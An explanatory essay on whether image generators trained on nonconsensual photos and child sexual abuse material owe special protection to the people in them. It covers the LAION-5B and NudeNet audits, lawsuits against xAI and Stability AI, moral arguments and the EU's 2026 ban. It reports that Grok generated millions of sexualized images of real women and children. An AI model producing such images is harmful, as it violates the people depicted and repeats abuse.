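# Should an AI model trained on nonconsensual images treat the people in them differently?

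## What nonconsensual training material is and what a model could do differently

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, is a computer program that produces a picture from a written request. Developers train these models on billions of captioned pictures, most of them copied from the open web. Many of the pictures show real people who never agreed to the copying or the training. Most of these are ordinary, such as holiday snaps, profile photographs, and pictures from a school newsletter. Some are intimate images that a former partner or a stranger put online, and a small number record the sexual abuse of children. The subject of a training image is the real, identifiable person who appears in it. Anyone with access to a model can use it to make new pictures, and some subjects have good reason to care what those pictures show.

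### How an image model is trained

Building an image dataset starts with collecting pictures, usually from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages in bulk. The compilers extract each image's address and its alt text, the short description a web page includes for readers who cannot see the picture. They use the alt text as the caption, then run software to discard pairs in which the words and the picture plainly do not match.

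LAION, a German nonprofit, made its LAION-5B dataset this way, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies online harms, explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the dataset links to images but doesn't contain them. It has more than five billion links, along with captions and a few technical details. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from their original addresses. Copies therefore end up on the computers of people the subjects have never heard of, and may remain there after the photographs disappear from the web.

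Training teaches the model to restore spoiled pictures. The training program adds random speckle ("noise") to a picture and gives the result to the model along with the caption. The model estimates the noise. The program compares that estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the model's parameters, the huge set of numbers that determine its output, so that the next estimate is slightly closer. After many rounds, with noise ranging from faint to total, the model can generate a picture from a typed request. It starts with nothing but noise and, guided by the words, subtracts its estimate a little at a time until a picture remains.

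The finished model does not contain a folder of its training pictures. An early version of Stable Diffusion fits in a file of a few gigabytes, or a couple of bytes for each training picture, which is far too little to store them all. The parameters mostly hold general information about how faces, rooms and daylight tend to look, and which words go with them. But some individual pictures leave a much stronger trace. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers have extracted near copies of particular training images from Stable Diffusion.

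### Kinds of nonconsensual material

Nonconsensual material means images that somebody made, shared or collected without the subject's consent. Nearly all of it is ordinary photographs, and people were collecting it before image generators existed. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) counts several tens of millions of pictures of people in the image datasets of peer-reviewed research and finds that researchers obtained all of them without the subjects' consent or awareness. Ordinary photographs can still be harmful. LAION (2024) received 399 links from Human Rights Watch to pictures that might expose private information about children. It confirmed the problem in only some of them but removed them all.

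Intimate images are a more serious matter. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, defines image-based sexual abuse as taking, creating or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. A web crawler cannot distinguish a nude picture that a woman posted herself from one that an ex-boyfriend posted to hurt her, so both end up in the data. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B held a lot of nonconsensual intimate imagery, and that most of the people in such pictures probably never wanted them distributed. Smaller and more carefully assembled collections have had the same problem. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found "up-skirt" photographs and voyeuristic beach shots in ImageNet, a standard research dataset.

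Researchers sometimes seek out this material. People who build nudity detectors, for example, need nude pictures to train them on. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers that used datasets of nude images and found that researchers regularly collected nonconsensual nudes. In a position paper with the same title, Cintaqia and colleagues add that some researchers also distributed the images or published them with the faces uncensored.

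Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the most serious kind of nonconsensual training material, and most countries make it a crime to produce or possess it. In the United States, even accidental viewing or possession is a federal crime, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Laws on intimate images of adults vary from place to place. In practice, the two kinds of images are hard to tell apart, because nobody can reliably tell from a picture whether its subject was seventeen or nineteen.

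A person can agree to be photographed without agreeing to publication, or agree to publication without agreeing to the picture's use in training. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes people who posed for three research collections of faces. They gave informed consent on terms that forbade redistribution, but an exhibition later displayed the faces publicly. Hong and colleagues describe a high-school student who gave an interview and a photograph to a news site for a story about a queer event. The student had agreed to publication for that article and its readers, but the picture ended up in a training dataset with the student's name. Very often, someone else uploads the picture and the subject does not choose publication at all.

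Most of the photographs whose history Hong and colleagues could trace went online before 2022, when hardly anyone posting a picture could have had image generators in mind. Websites that have since changed their rules did so too late to protect pictures that had already been downloaded. When the same team tried a sample of the links in April 2025, about a fifth of those that failed did so because the site refused access, though the pictures had downloaded without trouble two years earlier. Laws also differ. European data protection law still treats a scraped photograph as personal data, whereas California's privacy statute exempts some of what people have made public themselves.

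### The LAION-5B audit

Until late 2023, the evidence of abuse images in these datasets was anecdotal. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had flagged some of the images in online forums since April of that year, but hardly anyone could lawfully check. Thiel began investigating in September after a tip from another researcher, Alex Champandard, who had found a caption in LAION-5B that seemed to describe the exploitation of a child. The first sample Thiel tested produced no matches.

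*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) sets out a method based on hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image, and child-protection organisations keep long lists of hashes of known abuse pictures. Some hashes match only exact copies, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, uses a kind of hash that also matches very similar pictures.

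Thiel's team sent PhotoDNA the web addresses of the entries most likely to be illegal. The service fetched each picture, took its fingerprint and compared it with the list. The researchers never downloaded or looked at the images. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully view such material. The analysts removed false matches and marked the cases where they could not judge the subject's age. The team used the confirmed matches to choose more entries to test. Software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that were on no list, and the most likely ones also went to the Canadian analysts.

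According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team went through more than 32 million entries. It found 3,226 suspected items, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. These are counts of images and don't show how many children were involved, because some pictures occur more than once. The team considered this repetition a problem in itself because it reinforces "images of specific victims", as quoted by 404 Media. A picture that recurs in the data is more likely to leave a recognisable trace in the model. Thiel told 404 Media that the output might come to resemble real people whose images were in the training data. He was more cautious about the wider effect. A model can combine what it has learned about children and about sex without having trained on any abuse image, so he thought the 1,008 pictures probably had some influence,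 though not necessarily a drastic one.

The study called its count a significant undercount, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked were already dead and hash lists cover only previously reported material. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found. LAION disagreed. It withdrew the dataset, compared it with some 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, and in August 2024 reported 2,236 matching links, including the original 1,008. It called this an upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because LAION's upper bound applies only to images those organisations had already catalogued. Its method would miss altered copies of those images and any images of abuse that nobody had yet reported. Thiel's figure is a guess that includes this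 uncounted material.

Finding an image in LAION-5B does not prove that a given model trained on it. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and that another firm, Runway, had released the widely used version 1.5. According to Thiel, the earliest models trained on a broad cross-section of the data, including explicit pictures. Anyone who wants special treatment for the people in a model's training data must first know who they are, and the record of which images were used is uncertain.

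### Later audits

The problem extends beyond LAION-5B. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors and that had been available for download since June 2019. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects to be sexual abuse material or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of them show victims whom the authorities have identified or whom the charity already knew. The total is roughly one image in a thousand, compared with fewer than one suspected item per million entries in LAION-5B, although the review did not search for abuse images new to the charity. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a detector built from it.

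NudeNet also complicates the question of what training on a person's image does to that person. A nudity detector labels pictures and cannot generate them, so its behaviour poses none of the dangers that an image generator's might. The children in NudeNet were still wronged, because strangers copied and shared the record of their abuse for six years.

Hong and colleagues studied a less serious kind of nonconsensual material, personal information, in DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and 2.2 million downloads. They used software to flag personal information in a random 0.1 per cent sample, then checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, and a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. They estimate from the sample that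 the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 images of the résumés of real people whom they could have traced online.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector over 100,000 of the images and inspected by hand those where only the second detector found a face. The blurring had missed a real human face in 854 of them, which scales up to at least 100 million images in the full dataset. Most of these faces are small and of poor quality, so many would be hard to recognise. Users can also switch the blurring off. Since companies seldom disclose their training data, it is unclear which commercial models, if any, were trained on CommonPool.

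### What a model could do differently

Three behaviours are at issue, and training data bears on each in its own way.

An image model can generate a near copy of a training image, as Stable Diffusion has done in researchers' tests. Only people in the training images run this risk, because a model cannot copy a photograph it never trained on. If the photograph is intimate, every copy exposes the person in it again.

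Identifying someone means putting a name to the face in a photograph. The best-known case is Clearview AI, which scraped pictures from social media to build a facial recognition database that regulators in several countries judged unlawful. The danger comes from systems that take a photograph and return words or a match, because a scraped picture with a name in its caption can let a stranger identify the person in it. A text-to-image model does not identify people this way, since it only produces pictures.

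Sexualizing a person means making a sexual image of someone real. Jones (2023) reports in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* that in November 2023 police in New Jersey began investigating an incident at a high school where boys had used AI to make and share fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. Nothing in that account suggests that the girls' photographs had ever been in a training dataset, and they didn't need to be, because services that "undress" people work on whatever picture the user supplies. A person who has never appeared in any dataset can suffer this harm as badly as one who has.

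A developer who wants to change any of these behaviours can aim for removal or suppression. Removal means ending the influence of particular training images on the model's parameters, which in the strict sense requires retraining the model without them. Suppression means stopping certain outputs, regardless of what the parameters retain. Examples include Stability AI's filters on requests and finished pictures, and targeted refusal, in which a developer trains or filters a system to decline requests about particular people. The NeurIPS conference panel *Responsible AI Research & Unlearning* describes "unlearning" as "removal of data influence", but researchers apply the word to many methods that alter a trained model so that it acts as if it had not learned something. Such a method may achieve removal, suppression or neither.

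Who runs the model matters as much. A hosted model stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it only through the owner's service, so the owner can quickly add a filter that applies to every user. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Its makers can publish a safer version but cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. Thiel, who wanted models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 withdrawn if they lacked safeguards, estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from that version by the end of 2023. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed easy to download until Runway took it down in August 2024.

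Suppose an image model was trained partly on a scraped photograph of one woman, while another woman has never been in any dataset. Neither is famous. If a stranger asks the model for a nude picture of either, the developer has the same strong reason to refuse, and a general rule against sexual images of real people without their consent would cover both. People disagree about whether the first woman is owed anything beyond that rule, such as a refusal specific to her, the removal of her image's influence, or a stricter standard for any picture of her. They also disagree about whether the answer changes if the photograph is a record of abuse instead of a holiday snap.

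## The view that the people depicted are owed specific protection

The view that a developer owes more to the people in its training images than to other people is easiest to defend when the images record abuse. A survivor is now making a version of that argument in court. On 26 August 2026, identified as Jane Doe 1, she sued xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Earlier suits over Grok mostly concerned photographs of clothed people that users had it sexualize. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* describes Doe's suit as the first to accuse xAI of training on CSAM.

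### The survivor suit against xAI

According to her complaint, Doe was preschool age when a man began abusing her and recording the abuse to distribute online. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that the pictures have circulated since at least the early 2000s. Her lawyers say police have sent hundreds of thousands of files from the series to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The FBI still notifies her when images related to her abuse surface.

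Doe alleges that Grok generated new abuse images of her and that xAI trained Grok on the old ones. The two allegations need different evidence.

To identify the new images, her lawyers rely on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the charity that checked Thiel's matches in LAION-5B. The series is so well known that child-protection organisations hold digital fingerprints of it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, the lawyers say the Centre used those fingerprints to find AI-generated abuse images of Doe on X, the social network into which xAI has built Grok. Margaret Mabie, one of the lawyers, said that in many criminal cases over AI-generated material, nobody can prove that the child is real. She said the link to the series shows that the victim in this case is an identifiable, living person.

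If the Centre found such matches, they are good evidence that the new pictures derive from the old ones, but they don't show how. A model might produce a close resemblance because it had learned the series in training, or because a user supplied one of the old pictures. The complaint, as the Irish Examiner quotes it, alleges that Grok worked "using real images of Plaintiff and class members", which fits either explanation.

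The training allegation therefore rests on a longer chain of inference. Doe's lawyers point out that xAI's terms allow it to train on anything posted on X, and conclude that Grok probably took in whatever abuse images people posted there over the past year. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes an alleged cycle in which Grok's own abusive output went back into its training data. The lawyers cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced more than three million sexualized images in eleven days, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children. But a policy that permits training on public posts does not prove that xAI trained on these images, or that Doe's pictures were among them. xAI's training records might settle the matter, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can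 obtain them.

The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* reports that Doe seeks damages under Masha's Law, a US statute that lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation, and an order that xAI destroy any illegal material it holds. Gizmodo adds that the order would cover unpublished images that xAI could use for training. CyberScoop reports that she also wants injunctions against future sexual deepfakes and CSAM. None of these accounts mentions a demand to retrain Grok. That is a little surprising, because her lawyers argue that deleting individual pictures does not end the harm "as long as Grok retains the capability" to make more, and that any abuse material in the training data would probably keep influencing the model.

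These claims remain allegations. xAI did not answer reporters' requests for comment on the suit, though its owner, Elon Musk, had said in January that he knew of no such images. A judge would have to certify the proposed class before Doe could represent the thousands of people her lawyers have in mind. *Doe v. xAI*, a commentary written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), cites the court docket and gives 25 November as the date of the first case-management conference, where a judge sets the timetable. The court does not appear to have ruled on the allegations by early December. On a separate matter, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada held that a complaint about Grok's sexualized deepfakes was well-founded and not yet resolved, but that decision does not establish that xAI trained on anyone's abuse images.

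### Benefiting from a wrong

Suppose that some developer did train on a series like Doe's. The political philosopher Daniel Butt offers one reason why it would owe the people in the pictures more than it owes anybody else. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) he argues that people can have duties to the victims of wrongs they did not commit. His reasoning starts from what it means to condemn an injustice. Someone who sincerely thinks an act was unjust has reason to want its effects undone. If that person also holds a gain from the act while the victim still bears the loss, then keeping the gain is hard to square with the condemnation. For image models the argument would run as follows:

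1. Anyone who benefits from a wrong owes something to the victims who still suffer from it, even if someone else committed the wrong.
2. Whoever made or spread a nonconsensual image wronged the person in it.
3. A developer whose model learned from the image benefits from that wrong.
4. So the developer owes that person something that it does not owe to people outside the training data.

The argument applies even to companies that did nothing wrong themselves. A firm that builds a product on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may never have scraped any pictures, but its product depends on the scraping. Butt's argument isn't needed for a company that knowingly trained on abuse images, as Doe alleges xAI did, because ordinary responsibility for one's own acts is enough.

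Robert Fullinwider had already published a counterexample to the first premise in *Preferential Hiring and Compensation* (1975). Your neighbour orders a new driveway while you are on holiday. An enemy of his swaps the instructions, and the workers pave your driveway instead. You have benefited from a wrong, but Fullinwider doubted that you must pay for the driveway, since you had no say. A developer, by contrast, chose to gather pictures in bulk, and once it learns what the collection contains, it can choose whether to go on selling the model it trained on them.

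The third premise has a worse problem. Confirmed abuse images made up only about one in five million of the links in LAION-5B. A model trained without them would be just as valuable, and their presence is a legal liability. The model's value comes from the many holiday photos, product shots and stock photographs. So the argument from benefit gives the weakest support to protecting the people in the abuse images, whom almost anyone would want to put first.

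The best reply is that developers benefit from not checking their data, however little any one person's pictures contribute to the model. Checking five billion images takes time and money, and a developer who skips the check saves both. This leaves the abuse images in the data, which harms the people in them. Doe's lawyers also allege a more direct gain, saying that xAI designed Grok to answer requests for sexual content in order to "entice more users". If they can prove this, xAI profited from the kind of output that harmed her.

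### Harm that each use repeats

American law on restitution, the money that a court orders a convicted offender to pay a victim, supports an argument that doesn't depend on benefit. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a woman known as Amy sought about $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs from Doyle Paroline, who had pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, including two of her. Paroline had never met Amy, and thousands of other people had pictures of her, so her losses would have been much the same without him.

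The Supreme Court held that Paroline still owed Amy some restitution. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that every viewing of such images is in a sense a repetition of the abuse. The Court told lower courts to set an amount that reflected the offender's relative role in causing the victim's losses. Three of the four dissenters thought that the statute as written gave Amy nothing, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that Paroline owed the full amount. In 2018 Congress passed the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act, which is named after three survivors' pseudonyms and requires each offender who trafficked in a victim's images to pay at least $3,000 in restitution.

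Extended from offenders to developers, the reasoning would be:

1. Each further use of an abuse image harms the person in it again.
2. Copying the image into a training set is a further use, and so is generating a new abuse image from it.
3. Anyone who harms a person has a duty to stop and to make up for the harm.
4. So a developer that does either of these things has duties to the person in the image that it does not have to other people.

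In *Paroline*, the Court refused to treat a small share of a harm as no share, even though one collector among thousands had a minute effect on Amy. One picture among billions also has a minute effect on a model, and the Court's reasoning weakens the excuse a developer might make of that. But restitution follows a criminal conviction, and the people whom courts have ordered to pay it knew what they had. A developer that scraped an abuse image unknowingly is less to blame, although it has a duty to act as soon as it finds out.

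A critic could accept all that and still reject the second premise in the case of training. On this account, Amy is tormented by knowing that people are looking at her, but in training a program reads the file and adjusts some numbers without anyone looking. The law forbids possession as well as viewing, though, and for good reason. Somebody may open any new copy, and each one must be deleted before the record is gone. This reply seems right, but it makes training on the image a lesser wrong than showing it to people.

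Generating new images is a much clearer case because people look at them. US federal law counts a picture as child pornography if someone has altered it to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, which is why Mabie emphasizes the link between the new images and the known series.

The argument from repeated harm also applies fairly well to intimate images of adults that an ex-partner or hacker released, because the victim suffers again with each new audience. It doesn't apply to ordinary photographs, because they involve no original abuse that later use could repeat.

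### Control over one's sexual image

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) that people have a distinct interest in controlling who sees their naked bodies and who learns about their intimate lives. She thinks the law should recognize this interest separately from a general right to privacy. People need that control to form their identities and relationships, and those who lose it, most often women and members of minorities, may withdraw from work and public life. Citron counts sexual deepfakes as invasions of this interest. Whoever makes one takes over a decision about the victim's sexual identity that only the victim should make, even though the naked body shown is not the victim's own.

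An argument for specific protection could start from this interest and add two premises. One is that a sexual image made without consent overrides the person's decision, even when the picture is invented. The other is that training on someone's pictures makes such images of them easier to produce or more lifelike. The conclusion is that a developer must protect the people in its training data from sexual outputs more strongly than it protects other people.

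The first two premises are convincing, but they apply to everyone, so on their own they support only a general rule. Only the third premise singles out the people in the training images, and it is false in many cases, such as that of the New Jersey schoolgirls. Whether it holds for someone with one picture among billions depends on how much information about that person the model retains.

The third premise isn't needed for one group, people whose intimate images are in the training data. A developer that used such an image has already overridden the person's decision about who may have it and for what purpose. If Citron is right about the interest, those people have a complaint of their own even if the model never produces a sexual picture of anyone.

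### What survivors have asked for

Survivors and others targeted with Grok have mostly asked for safeguards that would cover everyone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a separate suit want AI companies to install more effective guardrails against abusive imagery and pay compensation. Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm that brought that suit in March, is seeking an injunction and punitive damages for people whose childhood photographs Grok allegedly altered. The Guardian's *My Picture Was Used in Child Abuse Images* (2026), an essay by a former child actor, calls for stronger accountability and regulation of the companies involved.

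The people depicted, however, describe a personal loss of control. In a statement that Lieff Cabraser published, the mother of one plaintiff in the March suit said her daughter feels "a complete lack of control over who has seen these images". The altered photograph was from the girl's eighth-grade graduation. Doe's complaint similarly describes victims losing control over images tied to their exploitation. A guardrail would stop some future images but would not affect those already in circulation.

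Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over sexualized images of her, has made the clearest demand for individual protection. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she wants damages, a declaration from the court, and the deletion of every copy of the images. She has also asked for an order under British data protection law requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. She is therefore asking for targeted refusal and, for future models, exclusion from training. Her request does not depend on whether Grok was ever trained on her photographs.

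Most of these demands come from people who went to court, and lawyers wrote many of them to fit the remedies a court can grant, so the demands are weak evidence of what survivors in general want. Some survivors might find it intolerable for a company to keep a file on them, even for their own protection, and others might never want to hear about the matter again.

### Money, deletion or changed behaviour

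Even if a developer owes something to the people depicted, it might not have to meet that obligation by changing what its model does. Butt's argument leads most naturally to money, with someone who holds an unjust gain handing over some of it. That doesn't require a model to treat the recipient differently afterwards. Courts also award restitution as money, after the harm. A critic can therefore say that a developer has met its obligation once it deletes the pictures, compensates the people in them and apologises, and that those people would then have the same protection from the model as everyone else.

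That reply works only for harm that is over. If the model can still produce new images of Doe's abuse, each one will be a new harm, and a company that only paid her for each would be buying a licence she never offered to sell. An apology would be worth very little while the company's product was still doing what it had apologised for. Deletion removes the files from the company's storage but leaves the trained parameters as they were, which is why Doe's lawyers say that removing individual images doesn't resolve the harm. So while the model can still produce such images, changed behaviour is the one thing the company owes her that nothing else can replace.

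It is less obvious how much of that change needs to be specific to her. A model that reliably refuses to make sexual images of any child will also refuse to make them of Doe. But that general rule would still allow a clothed portrait of a young girl whose face the model had learned from the abuse series. The picture would be harmless to almost anyone else, but Doe would see her own face at the age when a man was abusing her, taken from the record of the crime. She has a claim against that output that a child outside the data does not have, and a developer could not meet it by saying that the image was not sexual.

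General safeguards also fail sometimes. A developer that knows whose abuse images it trained on then has reasons to act for those people that it lacks for others, and it owes them some modest duties. It could prioritize reports about them, offer them help, and tell them what happened if they want to know. When its filters give an uncertain result for a picture, it could err on the side of protecting them, perhaps by checking the picture against existing fingerprints of known series.

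### A single holiday photograph

The case for specific protection is much weaker for a woman whose only connection with a model is one scraped picture of her on a beach. The picture doesn't record abuse that later uses could repeat. Her interest in controlling her sexual image is the same as anyone's, so she should get the same refusal as a woman who was never in the data. The remaining argument, from benefit, does apply to her because ordinary photographs made the model valuable, but her share is tiny. If a developer owed a billion dollars to the subjects of five billion pictures, the payment would be twenty cents per picture.

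A defender of specific protection can answer that the woman on the beach is still owed something, even if it is small. She lost a choice, so the fitting remedy is to let her make it now. If she asks the developer to stop using her photograph, it should comply without first demanding proof that she suffered. The right of erasure in European law gives this idea some legal form. The answer is sensible, but it concedes a good deal, because her special claim covers only the photograph. Any private person, whether or not they are in the data, could ask that the model never depict them, and there seems to be no reason to treat her request more favourably.

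"Ordinary" also covers a wide range of pictures. The CommonPool photograph of an unconscious child was not sexual, but a near copy of it could still do serious damage. The strength of a subject's claim should depend on what the picture reveals, not only nudity, and on how it became public.

### Subjects whom no output resembles

Most people in the training images will probably never appear in anything the model produces. The developer may still have wronged them, even though they have lost nothing and will never know. Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) contains a case that suggests why. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed, and leaves everything clean and undamaged. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because it was for you to decide who used your bed.

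Training on a record of someone's abuse is at least as clearly wrong as that nap, even if the resulting model only detects nudity. The analogy is weaker for the beach photograph. People who post pictures publicly accept some uses by strangers, and the two sides disagree about whether training is one of them.

This view faces the difficulty that a wrong of this kind is complete once the copying and training are done. If the model would never have produced an output resembling the subject, refusing to produce one does not repair the wrong. The subject's complaint would then be about the dataset, and the appropriate response would be deletion, or perhaps compensation.

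But nobody knows in advance which subjects those are. Doe could not have confirmed by examining Grok that it would never depict her. Fingerprints catch pictures that closely resemble known ones, so a generated image that put her in a new scene might match nothing on the lists, and the FBI would then send no notice. Other people can also train an open-weight model further, which can change its outputs long after the original developer has finished testing. A survivor has to live with that uncertainty, which she did nothing to create. If her pictures are in the training data, the developer put them there, so it is fair to ask the developer to guard against an output that may never come.

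## The view that training history should make no difference

One argument for ignoring training history is that everyone should have the same protection from sexual images. On this view, a developer could have extensive duties to people in general but no extra duties to those in its training data. Another argument is that the user who asks for an image is to blame for it. The two positions have little else in common, because the second leaves developers with very few duties.

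### The argument for equal protection

A fake sexual image hurts a woman just as badly if the model never trained on her photographs. Whether a crawler picked up her photographs is largely luck, since it depends on which site a friend posted them to and whether the links still worked when someone built the dataset. Luck seems a poor reason to give one woman stronger protection than another.

Another argument is that an equal rule is easier for victims to use. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so a woman who finds a fake nude of herself can't tell whether the model was trained on images of her. If her protection depended on that, she would need a company's records to know which standard applied to her. Under an equal rule, she only has to show that the picture is of her and that she didn't agree to it.

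A rule that gave its strongest protection only to people in the training data could easily have missed Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley. In February 2026 they and a third woman told a committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and of dozens of others. Their testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Guistolise said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Crawlers don't normally reach private accounts, so the photograph probably wasn't in any scraped dataset. Hurley said she had never taken or exchanged nude pictures. She missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and to help identify and warn the other women.

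### The Grok images

Grok is evidence of the same kind on a much larger scale. In late December 2025, X users gained a tool that let them edit a picture with Grok and post the result with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that people made three million sexualized images with it in an eleven-day period after the launch. According to testimony cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, that is about 190 images a minute and some 65 per cent of everything people made with the tool. "Sexualized" is broader than "nude", and some of the pictures may have shown invented people.

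*Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes large numbers of altered photographs of women and children in bikinis or less. Countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain responded with investigations and temporary bans. When NPR later asked chatbots to put a woman in a bikini, those from Google and OpenAI refused, and a free version of Grok returned an error.

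In many of these cases the user supplied the photograph, so the editing did not depend on whether Grok's training data included images of the person shown.

In March, Lieff Cabraser brought a class action for three Tennessee teenagers, and in July it added two more plaintiffs. One of them, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of her from a single family photograph, which showed her at about eleven, asleep on a couch. If she is right, making them would not have required any developer to train on that picture.

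The amended complaint also names Stability AI as a defendant. The lawyers allege that an app on one perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image tools, and that the company trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. As Lieff Cabraser describes it, the class covers everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures someone turned into sexually explicit content with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models. That definition doesn't depend on what the models were trained on.

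These are allegations. Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, did not respond.

### The European prohibition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) writes equal protection into law by adding two practices to those banned by the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One ban covers AI systems that generate CSAM, with exemptions for police work and safety testing. The other covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market. Courts have not yet had time to interpret them.

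The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Consent has to cover "that generation or manipulation", so a woman who once posed for a nude photograph has not agreed to a new picture based on it. A depiction counts as realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd or the body isn't the person's own.

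Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, break the rule in two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an app sold for undressing people.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome that users can reproduce without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

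A general-purpose product like Grok would normally fall under the second case. Deployers, meaning those who use a system under their own authority, break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so a boy who undresses a classmate in a photograph would fall under national criminal law instead.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, limits on use, abuse detection and a way to report problems. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. If someone bypasses them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.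 That wording matters for open-weight models, whose makers can't recall downloaded copies. A provider whose product is meant to make intimate images must also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

The exclusions are fairly broad, covering cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people nobody could identify, and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Some medical uses are also exempt, and so is brightening an existing intimate picture or changing its background, because that exposes nothing new. Because of the exclusion for partial nudity, the ban would not have covered some of the altered pictures on X, many of which showed people in bikinis.

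The legislators also wrote that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make such images. A company may therefore build a model that could make nude images of anyone, as long as it adds adequate safeguards before putting the model on the market.

The ban does not depend on who was in the training data. The article mentions training only in a list of features that might make the forbidden output foreseeable, and data cleaning matters only as a way to prevent that output. A company could therefore train on a clean dataset and still break the ban because its product undresses anyone the user chooses. It could also comply after training on stolen intimate pictures if its product reliably refused such requests, though it might well break other laws.

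The ban does protect people in the training data in one way, though it doesn't mention them. If a model reproduced a leaked nude photograph from its training data, it would be generating a realistic intimate image of someone without their consent. On a plain reading, the ban covers this even if no user supplied the picture.

### Criticism of how the EU made the rule

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, opposed the new bans in a joint paper with Amnesty International and seven other organisations. The groups accept that the harms are severe. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) objects first to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already allowed the Commission to propose changes to the list of banned practices every year, with time for an assessment and for consulting affected communities. Legislators instead put the bans into a bill that was meant to make technical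 simplifications and also delayed many of the Act's other safeguards. The groups warn against using "a headline ban" to make such a package seem to protect rights.

The complaint about procedure seems fair. The harm was urgent after January, but the bans didn't apply until December, and a proper consultation might have fitted into that time. It might also have dealt with a gap the groups point out, that companies in the EU can still develop and export systems they may not sell there.

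The groups think the ban is too broad and could restrict sex workers, sexual-health information, security testing and lawful sexual expression between adults. They also argue that it focuses too much on identifiability and body parts when the real issue for adults is consent. This second criticism is hard to reconcile with the final text, which bans nothing that the depicted person has explicitly agreed to.

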